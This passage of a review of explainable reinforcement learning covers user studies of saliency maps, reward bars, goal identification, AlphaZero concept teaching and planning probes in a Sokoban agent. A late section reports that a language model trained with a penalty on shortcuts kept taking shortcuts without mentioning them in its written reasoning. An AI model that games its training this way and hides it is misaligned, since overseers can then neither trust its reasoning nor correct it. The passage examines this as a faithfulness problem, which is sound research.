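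In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) doubted that laypeople could make sense of a full graph. Their method summarises a policy by listing, in order, only its landmarks, which are facts that become true in every successful run. For a policy that gets a traveller to a flight despite delays and detours, the summary might be the station, the shuttle stop, the airport, the gate and the plane. The user can then ask about a landmark, such as what would happen without the shuttle. The method needs a model of the environment. For the robot, the summary could be as short as "first the north row, then the goal", which anybody can remember, but it too describes only runs that begin at the start.

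## Did the explanations help the people who received them?

A summary such as "first the north row, then the goal" is easy to remember, but only an experiment with people can show whether it helps them understand or use the robot. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall directly within XRL, only 55 (23%) include a user study of their method.

### How often did anyone check?

The figure for explainable AI (XAI) as a whole is far lower. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which only 128, or 0.7%, had tested explanations on people. Taken at face value, the two figures would mean that XRL researchers test their methods on people more than thirty times as often as everybody else in XAI, which is hard to believe.

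Much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Saulières looked at papers that propose or use an XRL method. Suh's group searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of publications. They read only the 253 papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", and counted the rest as untested. The word "study" was not on their list, so the search would have missed *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, whose abstract begins "We present a user study". The 18,254 papers may also include some that mention explainable AI without proposing a way to explain anything.

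Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search is imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. The error may well be larger, because other reviews found higher shares. Of the two that Suh and colleagues cite, one by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had tested explanations on users, and one by Wells and Bednarz found user tests in 8 of 25 XRL papers. Milani and colleagues found them in 16 of 74.

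| Count by | Field | Papers | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | XRL | 13 | 5 (38%) |
| Wells and Bednarz | XRL | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Milani and colleagues | XRL | 74 | 16 (22%) |
| Saulières | XRL | 238 | 55 (23%) |
| Nauta and colleagues | XAI | 300 | about 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | XAI | 18,254 | 128 (0.7%) |

So XRL researchers probably test their explanations about as often as other XAI researchers do, which is not very often.

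Puiutta and Veith had complained about this in 2020, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted explanations to suit the user's experience, cultural background and knowledge of the subject, but found that only five of their 13 selected methods came with an evaluation of whether non-experts found them satisfying or useful. Even that count is generous, because it includes reward decomposition, whose inventors reported their test on laypeople in a separate paper, and the method of van der Waa and colleagues, who asked people only which explanations they preferred, whereas Puiutta and Veith defined interpretability by whether an explanation lets non-experts predict what the model will do.

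A user study can also be too weak to show whether an explanation helped. Many of the 128 user studies that Suh and colleagues found only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a study in which a group at Oregon State University recruited 124 people, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken a course on AI. Of these participants, 78% had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games.

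In the group's own simple strategy game, an agent controls a tank. At each decision point it must attack something in one of the four quarters of the map, such as a fort or a town. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. Participants worked through 14 of these decisions. Each time, they predicted what the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing else, and the other three also received an explanation:

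- saliency maps
- reward bars, a chart of the agent's decomposed Q-values, with six types of reward for each possible attack
- both maps and bars

The program created the maps by making meaningful changes rather than blurring the screen. For example, it turned an enemy into a friend or altered an object's health by 30%. It then measured how much the agent's estimate changed.

After the last decision, everyone described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic facts, for example that the agent tries to maximise its score.

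| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 0.012 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars also helped some people find a flaw in the agent. During training, it had sometimes attacked at random in order to explore, and these attacks could hit a friendly fort. Its learning algorithm, SARSA, includes the losses from such future mistakes in the Q-values. The agent stopped acting at random after training, but its estimates still included heavy losses from attacks on friends that it would no longer make. Eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half of the participants had seen them, so if the bars made no difference, the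 chance that all eight would come from that half was roughly 1 in 250.

The evidence that the maps helped people notice how the agent behaved is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed, 10 had seen maps, only two or three more than we would expect by chance.

The results for predictions were much less encouraging. No group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the 14 decisions, and no explanation was best throughout. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right anyway. At two others, no group did better than guessing. At three more, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At one of these three, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One person without explanations assumed it would and was right, while one with both tried to combine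 the agent's health, the friend-or-enemy map and other clues, and got it wrong.

Participants who received both maps and reward bars had a lot to read. With four possible targets, the program computed 24 reward bars and could draw five maps for each. Receiving both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. These participants ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

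In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also report how participants rated their own effort on a standard questionnaire. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. They call the combined explanation "far from a panacea".

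Oddly, the people who described the agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting it. One possible reason is that the bars displayed part of the right description. Somebody who has looked at expected rewards for an hour will probably write that the agent adds them up, but may still be unable to do the sum for a new map. By contrast, the causal explanations of Madumal and colleagues did improve predictions, though only the simpler version did so significantly.

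### Which goal is this agent pursuing?

Asking people to predict an agent's next action is a narrow test of an explanation, because the agent maximises its return over a whole game. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to work out what an agent was trained to do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive, and penalising the fourth for every moment it survived.

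The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and the person chose among the four goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also shows how often people said they were confident or very confident, and how often they were right when they said so.

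| What people saw | Correct | Confident | Correct when confident | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

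With 400 answers for each type, guessing would usually give between 21% and 29%, so the saliency maps and the next-action sentences did not measurably help. The expected rewards helped mainly with one goal. The agent trained to lose lives was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign, and they identified its goal 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

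Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. Those who were very confident after reading sentences that gave the next action were right only 21% of the time. Participants rated their understanding almost as highly with these sentences as with the videos, but were right about half as often with the sentences. The expected rewards ranked second for accuracy and last for self-rated understanding.

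The poor result for saliency maps is weaker evidence against them than it may seem, because SARFA is designed to show which parts of the screen affect the next action, not to reveal a goal. The two explanations that did best both describe the future, which suits a question about an agent's goal, and Towers had developed both of them. The videos may also have succeeded simply because viewers could see what the agent was doing, such as chasing ghosts. The survey had no group that watched an ordinary clip of the agent playing, so we can't tell what the method for choosing the clip added. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants found the task confusing and that the survey had no attention checks.

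### Cooking with an agent that explains itself

In the experiments with the tank and with Ms. Pac-Man, people had time to study an explanation. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested explanations on people who were busy playing a game. Their 38 participants played Overcooked-AI, in which two players share a kitchen and have to make and serve soup. The other player was a learned agent with two levels. A "manager" chooses one of 12 sub-tasks, such as picking up an onion, and a "worker" carries it out. Because the agent acts by choosing a sub-task, announcing that choice accurately describes what it is doing. Some participants received the announcements as text, some as speech, and some not at all.

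The explanations did not significantly affect performance, although there were signs that people who received them improved faster. Spoken explanations, but not written ones, significantly weakened the bond people reported with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that a voice leads people to expect a real partner. This agent could not be one, because its manager chose again at every step and had no plan to follow.

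A null result from 38 people is weak evidence that explanations make no difference. Even with two equal groups, a study this small has an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Many participants were experienced gamers, who may not have needed help. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a study by Paleja and colleagues in which people built things in Minecraft with an agent whose policy was written by hand. Novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing, but not when they saw its whole decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations, perhaps because reading them interrupted their play.

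Explanations have also had clearer successes. Boggess and colleagues tested their 2025 method for teams of independent agents against an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method. People answered more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations and also rated them higher. Because the study compared two kinds of explanation, it doesn't show how much better either is than none.

### Testing what people can do

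Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should stop treating good ratings as proof of a good explanation. Ratings measure opinions, and they may depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Somebody who debugs an agent or works with one needs an explanation with "actionability", which Gyevnar and Towers define as its ability to affect or change what people do. They propose several ways to measure this, which are easy to try on the robot that takes the long way round the pillar.

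| Measure | Question about the robot | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it go from the north-west square? | People may guess correctly without the explanation |
| Goal | Is it avoiding a danger or going for a bigger payment? | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Counterfactual | What change to the building would make it go east? | Finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computing |
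| Joint task | How quickly do a person and the robot finish a job together? | A team may do well without any explanation |

Someone who has memorised "go clockwise, but from the wet floor go east" would get full marks for predicting the robot's next actions without necessarily knowing about the trap. The counterfactual question would test whether they know about it. If the chance of sliding fell from 20% to 17%, going east from the start would be worth 0.9 × (0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 10) = 5.94, slightly more than the 5.90 for the long way, and the robot would cross the wet floor. Nobody could work that out from the rule, but a person who knows about the trap could at least say that a drier floor might change the robot's route.

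Each test also restricts which explanations researchers can use. If people have to predict the next action, the explanation can't mention it, even if a real user would want to be told. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend starting from the purpose and the audience, and including a group that receives no explanation. Without that group, researchers can't tell whether the explanation helped or the question was easy.

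### What are ratings good for?

Two studies from 2025 on XAI in general support the distrust of ratings. Both used "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information. An example would be "the robot goes north because north is the action it has selected". In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people were about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with ones they could act on. People with useful explanations did not score significantly higher than people with none, although the difference was close to significant. *Beyond Satisfaction*, which used a problem about Social Security benefits, also found that satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores, but there useful explanations did produce measurable gains.

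There are still good reasons to ask people what they think. An operator who dislikes an explanation may stop reading it, however much it would help. Some drawbacks are also hard to find without asking. Anderson's participants had to say how demanding the bars were, and researchers could not have learned from the Overcooked players' scores that the voice put them off. Confidence is also worth recording, because someone who is wrong but confident after an explanation may act on the mistake, when an unsure person might look for more information. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to collect both self-reports and measures of performance, so that they can check whether people's beliefs about their own understanding match how they perform.

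### Can a computer do the checking?

Computational measures don't require recruiting people. The usual one is fidelity, and Saulières lists others, such as how simple a surrogate policy is, how much performance it loses and how stable the explanations are. A program can run the same check on thousands of explanations, which makes it practical to compare many versions of a method before showing any to users. Saulières also describes a test that uses the game Connect Four. An agent sees only the squares that an explanation marks as important, and the researchers count how often it still wins. If it keeps losing, the explanation has probably left out something that matters.

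People can't replace these checks because they are bad at noticing incorrect explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), another study of XAI in general, gave people explanations of varying correctness and asked them to predict the AI's decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, and predictions had deteriorated more sharply than these ratings. Averaged across the conditions, none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. A false explanation can therefore satisfy many users, and fidelity is one of the few defences against it.

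People may draw the wrong conclusion even from a faithful explanation, as Atrey and colleagues showed for saliency maps. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving.

Some recent work combines a computational test with a small user study. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) graph how quantities in a strategy game, such as the number of enemy barracks, affect one another. They measured fidelity on standard RL tasks, then asked experts to try the tool. The experts found it useful for inspecting strategies. Zhang and colleagues rightly call this study exploratory. The experts' opinions are a good reason to run a further test, such as asking people to find a known flaw in an agent with and without the graphs.

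### When do explanations help?

Some explanations of learned policies do help laypeople. Besides the causal explanations for StarCraft, HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people pick the better Ms. Pac-Man player, and critical states helped them decide which driving policy needed watching. Each explanation gave people information they needed for the task. Seeing two players in difficult situations helps people choose between them, and knowing what a StarCraft move leads to helps people predict it. The tank experiment suggests that adding more information doesn't reliably help and may hinder people.

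The evidence isn't enough to rank the methods. Researchers usually tested their own method, on their own agents, with a task that suited it. Towers and colleagues compared four types of explanation on the same agents, but a different question could have reversed the order. The inventors of the methods in the other 183 papers in Saulières's count ran no user study, so we can't conclude that those methods don't work.

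The evidence is even weaker for people who depend on an agent in their work. The participants were mostly students and people recruited online, who spent 15 minutes to two hours on a game. They had no knowledge of a power plant or a patient against which to check an explanation, and little to lose by believing a bad one. Elizalde and colleagues came closer to real use in 2008 by testing explanations with potential power-plant operators, but they had only ten participants.

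## Who are the explanations for now?

The ten people who tested the explanations for power-plant operators were potential users of the system, which is unusual for research participants. Khan and colleagues also found their intended users, who were students on their own campus. Hayes and Shah wrote for people who work alongside robots. Many later tools are for the developers and researchers who train the agents.

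Developers are a convenient audience because they already have agents they don't understand, and they can retrain an agent if an explanation reveals a fault. Some of the earliest work on explaining deep RL was also for them, including the maps of DQN's hidden layer.

Researchers still study explanations for laypeople. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* had many successors, and *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues' report of a 2024 seminar, summarises a talk about a study of more than 800 people in simulated self-driving cars. The car told them, for example, what manoeuvre it would make next or why it had not done something else. These notifications could increase understanding and trust, and the talk reports significant increases in both for people over 60 who did not distrust the system beforehand and had used automated driving features.

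### Watching an agent learn

A developer who trains an agent usually sees a curve of its average score, which may show that the agent has stopped improving but not what it is doing wrong. Nobody can watch millions of moves to find out. In *DQNViz*, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a set of linked displays to help developers find such faults. The user zooms in through four levels, from an overview of the whole training run to short stretches of play in Breakout. The user can also see which parts of the network are most active at any moment.

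The system finds stretches of play worth watching by searching for patterns in the moves. Breakout has only four actions, so a game can be written as a string of letters. If L means left and R means right, a search for LRLRLR finds moments when the paddle jitters on the spot. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) lists four behaviours that the system picked out during training: repeating, hesitating, digging and bouncing. Experts could then use the displays and the video to explore what caused the bad behaviours.

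Wang and colleagues also used the patterns to improve training. A DQN agent makes a small share of its moves at random so that it keeps discovering alternatives, and they used pattern detection to time those moves better. Here the explanation's users could act on it, but a layperson deciding whether to rely on the agent would learn very little from the same displays.

Even developers may not be able to use DQNViz on their own agents. Saldanha and colleagues (2019) criticise it in *ReLVis* for being specialised to a single environment. Jittering, for example, is easy to define for a paddle that moves left and right, but a developer training a warehouse robot would have to work out an equivalent.

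Researchers can easily find developers to test such tools, but the tests often have few participants. *DRLViz* (2019) tested a tool for examining an agent's memory with three people, all experienced in building deep RL models. After a ten-minute demonstration, they spent 35 minutes exploring the recorded play of an agent that one of them had trained. The tool helped them form hypotheses but not confirm them, and Atrey and colleagues concluded the same about saliency maps.

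### Six questions about one robot

Bekkemoen writes that explainability is meaningful only in relation to a particular audience, such as developers, domain experts or end-users. An explanation that helps an AI researcher may be incomprehensible to the system's user. Bekkemoen lists six types of question people ask. The answers below are for the robot in the building with the wet floor, and the last column suggests who might ask each question.

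| Question | Answer | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | It goes clockwise round the pillar, but east from the wet floor. | A safety inspector |
| What will it do? | Go two squares north, two east and two south. | Somebody working in the north row |
| Why does it go north? | That way leads to the goal without any risk of the trap. | A visitor |
| Why doesn't it go east? | It would fall into the trap one time in five. | A visitor who can see the goal |
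| What if somebody sets it down on the wet floor? | It will go east and may fall into the trap. | A caretaker who has to move it |
| How can I get it to go east from the start? | Set γ below 0.88 and retrain it. | A developer |

The last answer doesn't help the caretaker, who can dry the floor but can't change γ. Even then, the robot would have to learn again before it took advantage of the dry floor. Bekkemoen calls an explanation "actionable" if it mentions only things its recipient can adjust, which is a narrower sense of the word than Gyevnar and Towers use.

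No single method answers all six questions well. Bekkemoen points out that surrogate policies can answer a specific "why" question, but summaries of important moments can't. A readable policy shows what the agent would do in any state, but not where its actions lead, because it selects each action using only the current state. Combining methods would cover more questions, but people in the tank experiment who received two kinds of explanation often ran out of time.

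Bekkemoen also lists reasons for wanting explanations. Most concern the agent. People want to know whether to trust it, how to correct it or whether it is fair. But some people want new insight into the problem the agent has solved, and don't need to use the agent.

### Can AlphaZero teach chess to grandmasters?

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

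They represent an idea, or "concept", as a list of weights v on the numbers that the network computes for a position. To find concepts that are both useful and new, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something that it learned late in training.
2. Take the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers and some inferior ones. Call the network's numbers after t moves zₜ⁺ for the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ for an inferior one.
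3. Look for a v with few non-zero weights such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step. The concept is then at least as strong in the preferred continuation throughout. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, reverse the inequality.
4. Test whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and has to improve on others.
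5. Keep the concept only if it is easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

As an example of the third step, suppose the network computed only two numbers, 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 1 and 1 in the inferior one. Weights of 1 and 0 would satisfy the condition, giving 3 for the preferred continuation and 1 for the inferior one. The real layers have thousands of numbers, and many of the resulting concepts are familiar or apply to only one position. The fourth step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fifth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2%.

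The surviving concepts have no names or written descriptions, so the four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, had to learn them from examples. They tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

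| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about one time in nine. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas, but they call the study only a proof of concept. They did make this comparison with the student networks, which learned considerably more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

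In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked an enemy pawn into attacking it, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around the enemy king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

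A layperson gains little from this directly. The researchers describe the concept in terms of motifs that "leverage the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and prophylactic goals", which won't help a beginner. They chose top players because they suspected only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn the concepts, and they expect other people may need a different kind of teaching. Laypeople are more likely to benefit later, if grandmasters can put the ideas into words for them.

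### Does an agent without a model plan ahead?

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that had learned without a model of its game was planning its moves, a question that mainly interests researchers. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The agent behaved as if it planned, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. Complicated rules of thumb could also have produced this behavior, so the researchers looked inside the network.

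They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its actions. They tested for this in three stages.

They began by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next enter from, if at all, and another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the layout of the board, so the network had evidently already computed much of what was needed to predict its own future moves.

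The researchers then drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes grew from both ends at once. In some puzzles, the agent started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

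Finally, they tried to change the plan. Each possible prediction for a square corresponds to a list of weights w, and adding these weights to the network's numbers g for that square should make the agent adopt the prediction:

g ← g + w

They designed puzzles in which either the agent or a box could take a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the required direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also added random weights of a similar size. The table shows the success rates for each of the network's three layers.

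| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often in some cases, though their success varied a lot from one set to the next. The probe weights did better everywhere, and by a very large margin in the third layer. This is much better evidence than a caption under a saliency map, because the researchers predicted what the agent would do after a change, and the prediction could have failed. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps because Atrey and colleagues had criticized them.

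The result weakens the contrast between planners and model-free learners. Yau and colleagues' argument about what Q-values can't reveal still holds, but a deep network computes many other numbers to choose an action, and in this agent some of them represent where the boxes are going. A developer may therefore be able to recover some of an agent's expectations after training without having recorded them earlier.

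It is unclear how widely this applies. The researchers had to guess which concepts the agent would use, which was easier because the network's layout matches the game's grid. They found similar evidence in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

This method seems more promising for laypeople than the one for chess. Anyone who knows the rules of Sokoban can read the arrows, which show where the agent plans to push a box. However, the arrows sometimes have gaps, and Bush and colleagues tested them on the agent, not on users.

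### When the agent writes down its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers now train these models partly by RL, and people read the written reasoning as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, so it seems to belong to XRL.

Leading overviews of the field don't yet treat a language model's written reasoning as an explanation. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues trace explanations for RL from Khan's work on MDPs to recent counterfactual methods without mentioning written reasoning. At the 2024 seminar, one speaker had used a language model to write part of a game-playing agent, and another discussed how methods that trace a network's output back to its input could reveal how language models reason. Neither treated the model's own text as the explanation.

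Bush and colleagues come closer by comparing their agent's changes of plan to those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by RL, which sometimes corrects itself in its written reasoning. But they treat such text as behaviour that itself needs explaining, and look for the explanation in a network's internal numbers.

Readers have good reason to be cautious about the text. In October 2026 Google reported, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

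Anyone who had judged that model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. XRL researchers would call this a loss of fidelity. The Frogger rationales had a similar weakness, but a separate network wrote them. In a language model, the same network writes the reasoning and gives the answer, but training can still weaken the connection between them. Tests like the one on the Sokoban agent could help by changing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes with it.

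### One field or several?

Baier and colleagues propose that researchers study explanations for sequential decision-making as a whole, covering any agent that makes a series of related decisions in pursuit of a goal. This would bring together XRL, explainable planning and explainable robotics. They argue that every method in one of these areas could in principle be used in the others, and that researchers in each area have concentrated on the problems that seemed most pressing and the information they happened to have.

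One of Baier and colleagues' examples is model reconciliation, a method from planning. If a visitor thinks the wet floor in the robot's building is dry, the robot's detour round the pillar looks foolish. Model reconciliation compares the visitor's beliefs with the planner's model and supplies the fact that makes the plan sensible, in this case that the floor is wet. Baier and colleagues write that hardly anyone has tried this in RL. Planning researchers could in turn borrow methods for communicating complicated policies, which RL researchers have studied more.

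Doing this in practice takes a lot of work, because a model-free learner has no explicit model to compare with the visitor's beliefs, so somebody has to supply one. An explanation based on that model would correct the visitor's idea of the building, but it might not match what the robot had learned.

The proposal grew out of the September 2024 seminar that the same researchers organised at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It brought together people from RL, planning, robotics, game AI and cognitive science. They started by defining their terms in separate groups, and each group defined sequential decision-making differently. The cognitive scientists pointed out that some sequential tasks may not involve decisions.

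The groups agreed more closely about users. The RL group wanted any classification of explanations to cover who the users are and what they want from one. A mixed group concluded that explanations should usually meet the user's need for information. The planning group suggested testing understanding by asking people to explain a solution to someone else, a harder test than most XRL studies have used.

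The seminar's report also acknowledges that some concepts belong to only one area. Its example is a doctor who uses a series of automated diagnoses of different parts of an MRI scan. The doctor may need an explanation of the whole series, but that explanation would not have to mention a policy or a reward function.

Bekkemoen, like Milani and colleagues, calls for methods designed specifically for RL. Bekkemoen argues that methods for classifiers explain only the immediate reasons for an action. An RL agent's user may also need to know the action's long-term consequences, the objective that the rewards define, and how the agent would respond if the environment changed.

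These are good reasons not to rely on tools made for classifiers, but they aren't reasons to avoid merging with planning. A planner's policy also has an objective and long-term consequences, and it can fail in a changed environment. Planning researchers have worked on explaining these things since before XRL existed.

Learning sets RL apart from planning. The tank agent and the blackjack agent, for example, both had misleading estimates left over from training. To find the cause of such errors, a developer has to examine the agent's training, whereas a planner that is given a correct model has no equivalent history. The developer therefore needs tools made for RL, such as DQNViz. But a visitor who asks why the robot takes the long way round needs to hear about the trap, whether the robot learned its route or computed it.
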